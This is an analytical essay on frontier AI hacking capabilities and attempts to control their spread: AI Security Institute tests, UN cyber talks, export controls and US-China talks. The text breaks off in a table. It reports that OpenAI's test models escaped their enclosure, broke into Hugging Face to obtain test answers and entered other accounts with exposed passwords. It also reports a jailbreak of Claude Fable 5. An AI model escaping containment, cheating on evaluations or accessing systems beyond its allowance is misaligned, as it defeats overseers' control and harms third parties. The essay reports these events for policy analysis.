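On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos & Cybersecurity*, a post on the personal blog brontosaurusrex (2026), quotes the company's main finding that the model could, when a user asked it to, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest, since repaired, was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system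 known mainly for its security.

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the model without putting the model on general sale, a first for the company. It instead gave access to a group of companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could look for flaws in important software.

The old flaws a model finds in widely used programs are in some ways better evidence of its ability than a test score, because the people who maintain those programs can check whether the flaws are real. These findings don't show how the model would do against a whole network, though the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* comes closer to showing that.

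The British institute began with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview could not complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the industrial ones, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack machinery.

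A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With so few attempts, the better result on The Last Ones could be luck. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least that much better about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that simulation before.

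Small gains in reliability make a large difference in a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and the model had one try at each, it would need a 96.3% chance of success per step to finish three attempts in ten, and a 98.4% chance to finish six in ten.

The institute also measures models' cyber abilities by the length of the tasks they can handle. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At those rates, task length would grow about 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster rate, but two models are too few to show whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

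The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked some common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once inside, and could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. But the institute limited how much computing each attempt could use, and results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more computing might do better.

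### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that someone had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that moved through several groups of internal computers over a weekend and reached some internal data and several of the company's service credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which AI model they had used.

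Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. It had made the models less likely to refuse and left out the usual filters to measure their full abilities.

The test environment had no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program and used it to reach the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke in to get them.

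OpenAI staff had told the models to attempt advanced attacks, removed the safeguards and built an enclosure that failed, but nobody there had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI found that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, so the incident appears to have combined a containment failure with an attempt to cheat on the test. In later updates, the company reported that the models had also used exposed passwords to enter four accounts on other services, and a few more during other tests. It shut down the prototype and brought in outside investigators, including METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

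Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article adds that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability. It also raises questions for arms control, because nobody intended the attack and there is no sign that any government knew about it at the time. The UN norm on the use of a state's territory covers only what the state knowingly allows.

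For five days the victim could not publicly say whether a criminal, a foreign government or something else had attacked it. The delay did little harm in a dispute between two companies that soon cooperated. If the models had broken into a rival country's defence ministry, that country's government might have had to decide how to respond before anyone explained the mistake.

The models that carried out the attack had been running without safeguards, while safeguards on other models hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse its record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the record contained real attack code. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days.

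### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

By the end of the year, officials in several countries were reporting more attacks by people using AI. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial models.

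Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate rose about eightfold. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

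It is hard to say how much of this rise AI caused. The Japanese figure counts breach reports, and one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to report. Many of these cases are thought to involve AI, but investigators often cannot see what software an intruder used. Still, three governments noticed an increase in the same few months.

The British centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the 2025 spying campaign, in which the attackers used familiar tools. The centre's view offers limited reassurance to the many organisations that have poor security and have so far escaped attack mainly because there were too few skilled attackers to target them all.

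### Attack against defence

Drew Breunig argues that security is becoming a contest of spending (summarised in Willison, 2026). In the British tests, models did better the more computing they used. If that continues, a system's owner will have to spend more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

An invented example shows how demanding this could be. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and its developers find and repair 90. If an attacker has a 30% chance of finding each of the other ten, the chance of finding at least one is 97%. If the developers repair 99, the attacker still has a 30% chance of finding the last one.

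The example assumes the developers and the attacker search independently. If they use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and developers who search first will remove many of the flaws the attacker would have found. One repair also protects every user who installs it, while each attacker has to pay for a separate search. Both points favour defenders who get a new model early.

Fixing software flaws may soon be harder than finding them, because somebody still has to write each repair, test it and get people to install it. Switzerland told the UN in July 2026 that AI models were overwhelming many software providers, particularly the people who maintain open-source programs. Germany made a similar point and added that the pressure was hardest on small countries. Volunteers maintain some of the most widely used programs, and if a model reports hundreds of real flaws in a month,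 they may not have time to fix them.

So far, AI seems to have helped well-staffed defenders and made things worse for others. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and had specialists who could rebuild the affected machines. When criminals locked Tonga's national health records in June 2025, hospitals went back to pen and paper until foreign partners helped restore the system.

### How the UN forum became permanent

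Governments discussed these threats from 2021 to 2025 in a UN working group open to every member state. The group agreed on three yearly progress reports before its last session, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*, and adopted its final report by consensus in July 2025.

The final report treated AI mainly as one of several emerging technologies that could change cyber threats. France later said the report recognised that concern about AI should not obscure its benefits for security professionals. Brazil welcomed the references to AI and quantum computing but thought states could discuss both in more depth. According to Serbia's summary, the report also found that some non-state actors now had abilities that only states used to have. The report did not attribute this proliferation to AI alone.

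The members also agreed to replace temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly set up in resolution 80/16. It followed six expert groups and two working groups over two decades, according to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*. The forum works by consensus in five-year cycles, each with a review conference.

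At an organisational meeting in March 2026, members elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, to chair the forum until the end of 2027, as Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* reports. But the meeting ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should lead the smaller groups that were to do the detailed work, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. López later chose people from Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead these groups. China objected in July that nobody had made such appointments without consensus since the UN cyber talks began in 1998.

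### What states said about AI in July 2026

The forum held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July. On the second day, OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The United Nations' transcript, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), records many speakers, including those from Botswana and Britain, warning that AI made attacks faster, larger or easier for people with little skill.

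Singapore thought AI was fundamentally changing cyber operations, while France thought it had not yet altered the nature of attacks but had increased their speed and scale. Four months later, the British cyber centre reached a conclusion close to France's.

Türkiye had the most detailed ideas. It worried that advanced general-purpose models would give criminals and terrorists abilities that only a few highly capable actors used to have, and it asked the forum to consider:

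- shared assessments of the risks from AI-enabled threats;
- voluntary norms and safeguards for developing and releasing highly capable models;
- responsible access to the most sensitive capabilities;
- an organised way to share information about incidents that involve AI;
- closer links with other international work on AI governance.

Two of these proposals, on safeguards and access, would extend the talks beyond how states behave to who can use a technology, which is the usual focus of nonproliferation. However, Türkiye wanted any measures to be balanced and to protect civilian uses.

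Switzerland saw no need for new norms on AI, arguing that the existing ones were not written for any particular technology and are broad enough to cover it. Estonia and New Zealand pointed out that other UN bodies already discuss AI governance, and Estonia said the forum was not the place to negotiate international rules on it. The Swiss argument works well when a government attacks a power grid, because the norm against such attacks applies whether or not the attackers used AI. It works less well for access to models, because the norms discourage the spread of malicious tools, and a model that can both repair and attack software doesn't clearly count as one.

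Algeria argued that the digital divide could become a security divide if a few countries or companies kept the most capable models to themselves. France also warned of a divide between those who have access to frontier models and those who don't. This concern resembles the dispute over technology transfers under the Biological Weapons Convention. Access may be more urgent for poorer states in the cyber case, because they need the same models to defend themselves against attackers who already have them.

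The major powers mostly repeated their older positions. Russia complained that technology companies, including AI developers, work for the intelligence agencies and armed forces of their home countries. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia also pressed for legally binding agreements. Cuba wanted a binding treaty too. The United States replied that such an agreement was impossible while some members were attacking others, and its statement on threats did not mention AI, according to the United Nations transcript of 21 July. Yet the American cyber agency had joined those of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in issuing a warning about frontier models, and Canada brought that warning to the forum's attention.

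Iran said it had suffered more than 100 cyberattacks a day during the American and Israeli bombing in February. It wanted the forum to take up new threats only after dealing with those that members had already raised. Because the forum works by consensus, it can easily spend years deciding what to discuss first.

### The December meetings

Two thematic groups are responsible for the detailed work and were due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. One deals with particular security problems and the other with helping states build up their defences, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation*. Their meetings are informal, and members expect them to produce practical recommendations instead of repeating the general debate.

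López ended the July session with a plan for the months between sessions, according to the United Nations transcript of the closing meeting. She would circulate a first proposal for topics around the end of August and send questions before each meeting. UN staff would set up a list of experts the groups could consult. She asked states to be flexible because there was no earlier model to copy and no time to negotiate every word.

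Many delegations wanted the group on security problems to start with ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, or with the protection of hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Italy and South Africa proposed AI. These proposals are compatible, since a discussion of hospitals would have to consider how AI changes attacks on them. China insisted that members either choose topics by consensus or let each state raise what it thinks important, and objected to the chair choosing the topics with the most support.

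States also disagreed about which outsiders could take part. Estonia, with the EU's support, kept out a Russian security company that it accused of helping Russian cyber operations, and Russia objected to four participants from Italy. These disputes matter for AI because private companies have most of the expertise on frontier models, and governments with few specialists depend on outsiders to explain the technology.

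Even if the December meetings went well, their recommendations would go to the forum's 2027 session, and states had not agreed on how to send them there. States could therefore respond jointly to the April 2026 models only after developers had replaced those models.

### The trade in hacking tools

Those who lack the skill to break into computers can also buy the means to do it. Companies sell spyware and other intrusion tools to governments, and some of these tools reach other customers. Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks outside the UN about this market. It produced a voluntary code of practice for states in April 2025. At the July 2026 session, France said negotiations on industry guidelines were starting that week.

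Unlike the Wassenaar controls, which apply to listed items, the Pall Mall Process sets out how governments should behave as responsible buyers and regulators. It can also include countries that belong to no supplier regime. Its focus on conduct avoids much of the trouble over technical definitions, but its code depends on each government's willingness to follow it.

There is little evidence that the code has changed anyone's behaviour. France told the UN about texts that states had adopted or were about to negotiate, but gave no example of a signatory that had refused a licence or stopped using a tool because of the code. Fifteen months after the code's adoption, France still called the uncontrolled spread of these tools a ticking time bomb. Algeria told the same session that recent investigations had found systematic abuse of spyware against officials, journalists and human rights defenders.

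Buyers and sellers in other countries could account for the market's growth, so it doesn't prove that the signatories have ignored their promises. Checking would require comparing what signatories bought and licensed before and after they signed, and governments usually keep such records secret. Brazil also objected that talks among like-minded countries have less reach and legitimacy than the UN forum, and it wanted the forum to take over discussions of intrusion tools.

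AI may also weaken the code by giving customers an alternative. A small police force or a criminal group that once had to buy an intrusion tool might instead build one with a general-purpose model. It is unclear whether guidelines for the intrusion industry would apply to the company that made the model.

### Can rules for states reach criminals?

The UN norms apply to criminals only through governments, which should not knowingly shelter attackers and should help other states pursue them. These duties can work when the government is willing and able to act. Stopping a gang that lives in one country and rents servers in another may require both governments to cooperate, and each may learn of the attack only after it is over.

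The European Union (EU) told the July session that states increasingly tolerate, support or control criminal groups and use them as deniable proxies. That month the EU and Britain imposed sanctions on Russian officials, companies and criminals whom they accused of working together. Russia called the accusations fabricated and complained that nobody had provided evidence or used the UN's list of official contacts. France and Germany replied that they had raised the matter through the proper channels. Both sides argued in terms of the UN norms, which don't provide for anyone to settle such disputes.

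Sanctions and public accusations also affect criminals less than they affect governments. Tonga, Australia and New Zealand jointly blamed an affiliate of a known ransomware group for the attack on Tonga's health ministry. The accusation showed that even a small country can, with help, trace an attacker, but it doesn't put anyone in prison. Portugal also described attacks by loose groups of teenagers and young adults who want attention more than money and have no government backing.

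Capable AI models make criminal gangs harder to detect. A gang that needed a dozen specialists might now need two people and a few AI agents, which leaves fewer suspects, payments and conversations for the police to find. A company may notice a gang using its commercial model and close the account, as Anthropic did in 2025, but no company can notice when the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers. The government whose territory the gang uses may then genuinely not know about it.

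Norms can still limit states' own actions and give victims a basis for asking other governments for help. Protection against criminals depends mostly on the police, on organisations that repair their systems in time, and on the companies that decide who can use their models. Of Türkiye's five proposals, only the one on access aimed directly at keeping the most dangerous abilities from criminals, and it would depend on the cooperation of developers who have no seat in the UN forum.

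## Attempts to control the spread of AI models, 2025 and 2026

Treaties and export lists have traditionally restricted weapons, ingredients and equipment. In 2025 and 2026, governments and companies also tried to restrict the AI models that might help someone make or use a weapon. A government cannot find every would-be attacker, but only a few companies build the most capable models, so watching those companies looks easier.

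Much of the thinking about how to control the spread of AI models comes from nuclear policy, where inspectors cover nearly every route to a bomb by tracking enriched uranium and plutonium. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a similar system for AI. They argued that even rival countries share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists.

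The plan has three parts, meant to stop an attacker from training a model, stealing one or getting help from one. Under chip security, governments would treat the advanced chips that train and run large models much like uranium. To catch smugglers, they would monitor shipments, keep inventories and use features that report a chip's location. Information security would protect a model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, from theft. Safeguards would make a model less likely to help a user who plans an attack.

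### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls took an inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. They were at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. AI's only comparable bottleneck is its chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) argues that export controls can't keep up with a technology so easy to copy and repurpose.

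Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe but thinks nonproliferation would fail because of falling costs. The best model costs more to train each year, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability drops quickly. Terrorists need only a model good enough for a particular attack, and since that level stays the same, reaching it gets cheaper over time.

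If a model able to guide a beginner through an attack cost $100 million to train at first, and the cost fell by two thirds each year, training one would cost about $11 million after two years and about $410,000 after five. A government that began by watching a handful of companies would end up watching thousands of firms and university departments. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with enough land came under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

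She is more supportive of chip controls that aim only to limit who can build the largest computing clusters, which may need hundreds of thousands of chips. These controls do not stop someone who has eight chips in a basement.

Useful and harmful skills are also hard to separate. A model that can explain why a virus culture died helps both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI blocks both beneficial and harmful uses, and becomes less feasible as more companies develop advanced models. It calls for governments to put more effort into reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

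Toner's version of this idea is the "adaptation buffer", the time between when a dangerous ability first appears and when it reaches models that anyone can get. Governments could use that time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. She supports limited restrictions that lengthen the buffer, so she disagrees with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang largely about whether restrictions can last.

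Toner is probably right about the long run, because prices are falling. But the buffer may be too short, as she concedes, and the problem is worse in biology, where defences such as new vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than software fixes.

### American controls on chips and weights

The US Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, required licences to export advanced chips worldwide. It also covered the weights of closed models, which their developers keep private, but not those of open-weight models. It would therefore have restricted a company that sent its weights to a foreign data centre but not one that published them.

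The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the government never enforced it. Nobody therefore knows how well a control on model weights would have worked.

The November 2026 rule deals with a gap in the chip controls, which could stop a Chinese company from buying advanced chips but not from renting time on them in another country. Exporters need a licence to supply a foreign data centre that will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because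 American officials think the chips might end up elsewhere. American companies that report on the chips' use are exempt from this requirement.

One of the bureau's reasons for the controls is that this computing power could help develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. The controls might slow a foreign government or a large company that wants to train its own model, but they would do little to stop a small group from running a model it has downloaded, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

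Europe has also focused on hardware. In September 2026 the European Commission added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to the EU's list of dual-use goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

### What the supplier regimes have done

The informal groups that coordinate export controls have moved more slowly than Washington. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological items, discussed AI, DNA synthesis and automation at its June 2024 meeting, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Australia Group Updates Export Control Lists Talks Enforcement* (2024). Two years later, its 42 member countries and the European Union met in Paris again. The chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026) records that they discussed AI and "noted both its benefits and risks", but it mentions no control on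 AI models.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and other dual-use goods, has not announced one either. The control-list changes in its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) concern items such as lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic materials. Its members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026.

Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement and could block a new control there. China belongs to neither group, and its companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so a control that both groups adopted would still miss much of the supply.

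A control list also needs a definition that a customs officer or a company lawyer can apply. Most entries describe something measurable, such as the size of a vessel or the purity of a material. The number of parameters in a model is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep getting the same ability from smaller models. A definition based on what a model can do would require tests that experts still disagree about. The problems with controls on intrusion software after 2013 showed how easily a loose definition can cover tools that defenders use.

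In November 2026, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are not members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

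### Release to chosen defenders

Companies acted before governments agreed. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a group of defenders through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start over attackers. The group had 11 founding partners (including Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Nvidia) and about 40 other organisations. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reports that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits for the project and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber.

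Glasswing resembles the process US officials follow when a government agency discovers a software flaw and they must decide whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for spying. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI who now advises Anthropic, describes Glasswing as one of the first attempts by a private company to manage such decisions. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, adds that disclosure only works if the vendor fixes the flaw quickly. Some vendors no longer exist, and power plant operators may go months or years without a chance to shut down for an update.

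The interviewer compared Mythos to the atomic bomb, which the United States alone possessed for four years. Buchanan expected the American lead on Mythos to last "for a while" because the model needed so much computing power, but he would not guess how long. Just Security is less optimistic and notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months. It also reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

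Restricted release suits cyber operations better than biology because partners can quickly fix the software flaws the model finds. Just Security also warns that other dangers may need a different approach.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

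Earlier drafts of President Trump's AI executive order set the testing period at 90 days rather than 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that some technology companies reportedly lobbied against the longer period. Thirty days may be enough to find out what a model can do, but organisations often take weeks or months to install a security patch once it is available. The tests also leave out chemical and biological weapons, which President Biden's revoked 2023 order covered along with cyberattacks.

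### Eighteen days of export controls on a model

On 12 June, ten days after signing an order that disclaimed compulsory licences, the administration imposed one on Anthropic under a different law. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model for selected partners, with fewer safeguards. In a letter, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

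According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all of them succeeded, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5.

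Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but its comparison is relevant because blocking one model removes little danger if weaker models can do the same thing. The result does not mean that those models matched Fable 5 in general, since the jailbreak had only got Fable 5 to do routine security work.

Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless requests from programmers more often. On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

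Lawyers doubted that the government had the power to do this. The Commerce Department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and a bill in Congress would have granted the authority the letter relied on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the control on a model and the control on access to it are both new. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

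A Lawfare essay criticises the process as arbitrary, with unknown standards and contested legal authority, and suggests that good relations with the government might have counted as much as safety. It also argues that checks on public release miss the risks from models that companies use internally. The July intrusion at Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's own tests, is an example of that risk.

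Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score each one on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how much effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

A scale like this could give governments a clearer reason to act or to hold back, but the companies that sell the models are designing it.

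The June controls took effect at once because Anthropic could switch off its models, which run on computers it controls or rents. No government can switch off an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Open weights and distillation

The capabilities of restricted models spread in two main ways. A developer may publish an open-weight model of similar ability, or someone may train a weaker model on the restricted model's outputs, a technique called distillation.

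In distillation, a company sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Securing the original model's weights does not prevent this, because the company needs only the model's answers. Filters that run alongside the original model do not carry over to the copy. They may, however, keep the most dangerous answers out of the training data, so the copy is more likely to inherit general skill in programming or chemistry than specific advice about weapons. The filters offer less protection against cyberattacks, because general programming skill is most of what an attacker wants.

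In September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI. It alleges that since at least late 2024 they had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but complain that the companies evaded access restrictions, for example by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and by sharing subscriptions among teams of developers.

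China's foreign ministry rejected the claims (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The two governments disagree about both the facts and the rules, and outsiders can hardly determine how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developer's own research. The answer matters less for the spread of dangerous capabilities than for trade, because either way a restricted ability may become available in a model that anyone can download.

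Restricting the best models may also encourage distillation. Just Security expects Chinese companies to try harder to catch up by any available means, because China's networks will remain exposed until those companies have comparable tools for defence.

The United States could keep Chinese open-weight models out of government contracts and sensitive infrastructure, and support American open models as an alternative. These measures might reduce dependence on China, but they would not reduce the number of capable models that an attacker could download.

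China has also proposed export limits. Its draft list from October 2026, described in PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), includes 23 AI technologies. It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for uses such as national defence. It could also restrict exports of models with certain world-leading abilities or with at least 2 trillion parameters, a size that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed.

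The Chinese commerce ministry said its reasons for the proposal included preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. One industry analyst said the proposal could be seen as a response to Western countries' sovereignty requirements on AI and other key technologies. The proposal could slow the release of the largest Chinese open-weight models, but only if officials treat publishing weights online as an export.

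### Who may defend themselves

Restrictions on cyber-capable models keep them from many governments as well as from criminals. By early June 2026, American agencies and Britain's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had also offered to the European Union. OpenAI had decided to give its specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the European Commission. Chatham House describes the rest of the world as excluded and warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American companies for their security.

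European officials have asked why a private American company should make decisions that affect their national security so directly. Algeria and France later warned the UN about the same gap in access.

Chatham House says that countries without frontier developers can either align with the United States or China in the hope of favourable treatment, or bargain with the companies together and share information among themselves. It warns that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis. Nine days after Chatham House published this warning, the Commerce Department's letter cut off users in allied countries along with everyone else.

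Defenders of the restrictions reply that every additional user gives attackers another way in. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan said that a model like Mythos would clearly favour attackers if anyone could use it. Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to its original group of roughly 50, and the US administration reportedly opposed the plan. If each organisation with access had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the expansion would raise the chance of at least one leak in a year from about 40% to about 70%.

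Stolen weights are a more serious leak than an account misused by an outsider, because a company can close the account once it notices the misuse but cannot take back the weights. But keeping the group small leaves the excluded organisations less time to prepare for attackers, who will eventually get similar models.

Countries without access still benefit when a Glasswing partner repairs software they also use. They benefit less if their hospitals or ministries depend on locally written programs, or on old systems that nobody updates. Governments could help them by sharing the flaws a model finds without sharing the model. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse to check flaws and distribute repairs within the United States, and a similar body could serve other countries. Its members would have to trust one another, because a list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker.

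## US-China talks and the UN Security Council, 2023 to 2026

Export controls and restricted releases in one country cover only the models its own companies make. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's first report, summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A criminal refused service by companies in one of these countries may be able to use a model from the other. Neither government can prevent this alone, so both have a reason to talk.

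### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The Biden administration held one official dialogue on AI with China, in Geneva in May 2024, which focused on military uses. According to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), former American official Ryan Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Also in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

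MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 restarted the talks. The company gave no Chinese organisation access to the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. China therefore had no way to examine a model that could find flaws in software China also used.

On 14 May, during President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol containing best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This was in effect a nonproliferation aim. But Bessent also said that Washington would contribute "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", which doesn't sound much like a joint text. Five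 days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, a looser commitment than a protocol.

Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed models (Curi and Caputo, 2026, in *Scoop*). Meanwhile, China's foreign ministry warned against "fear-mongering" by American AI companies that wanted to slow down. Trump said on 22 September that the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

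As a result of the Washington summit, both governments published statements on 26 September announcing a channel for AI-related incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also planned an AI dialogue for November.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in three ways, saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first would cover a defence system that has seconds to fire at an incoming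 missile, while the last might require only that a person order the operation, after which machines could choose the targets.

| Meeting in 2026 | What was announced | Who announced it |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A dialogue on AI | Bessent and China's foreign ministry |
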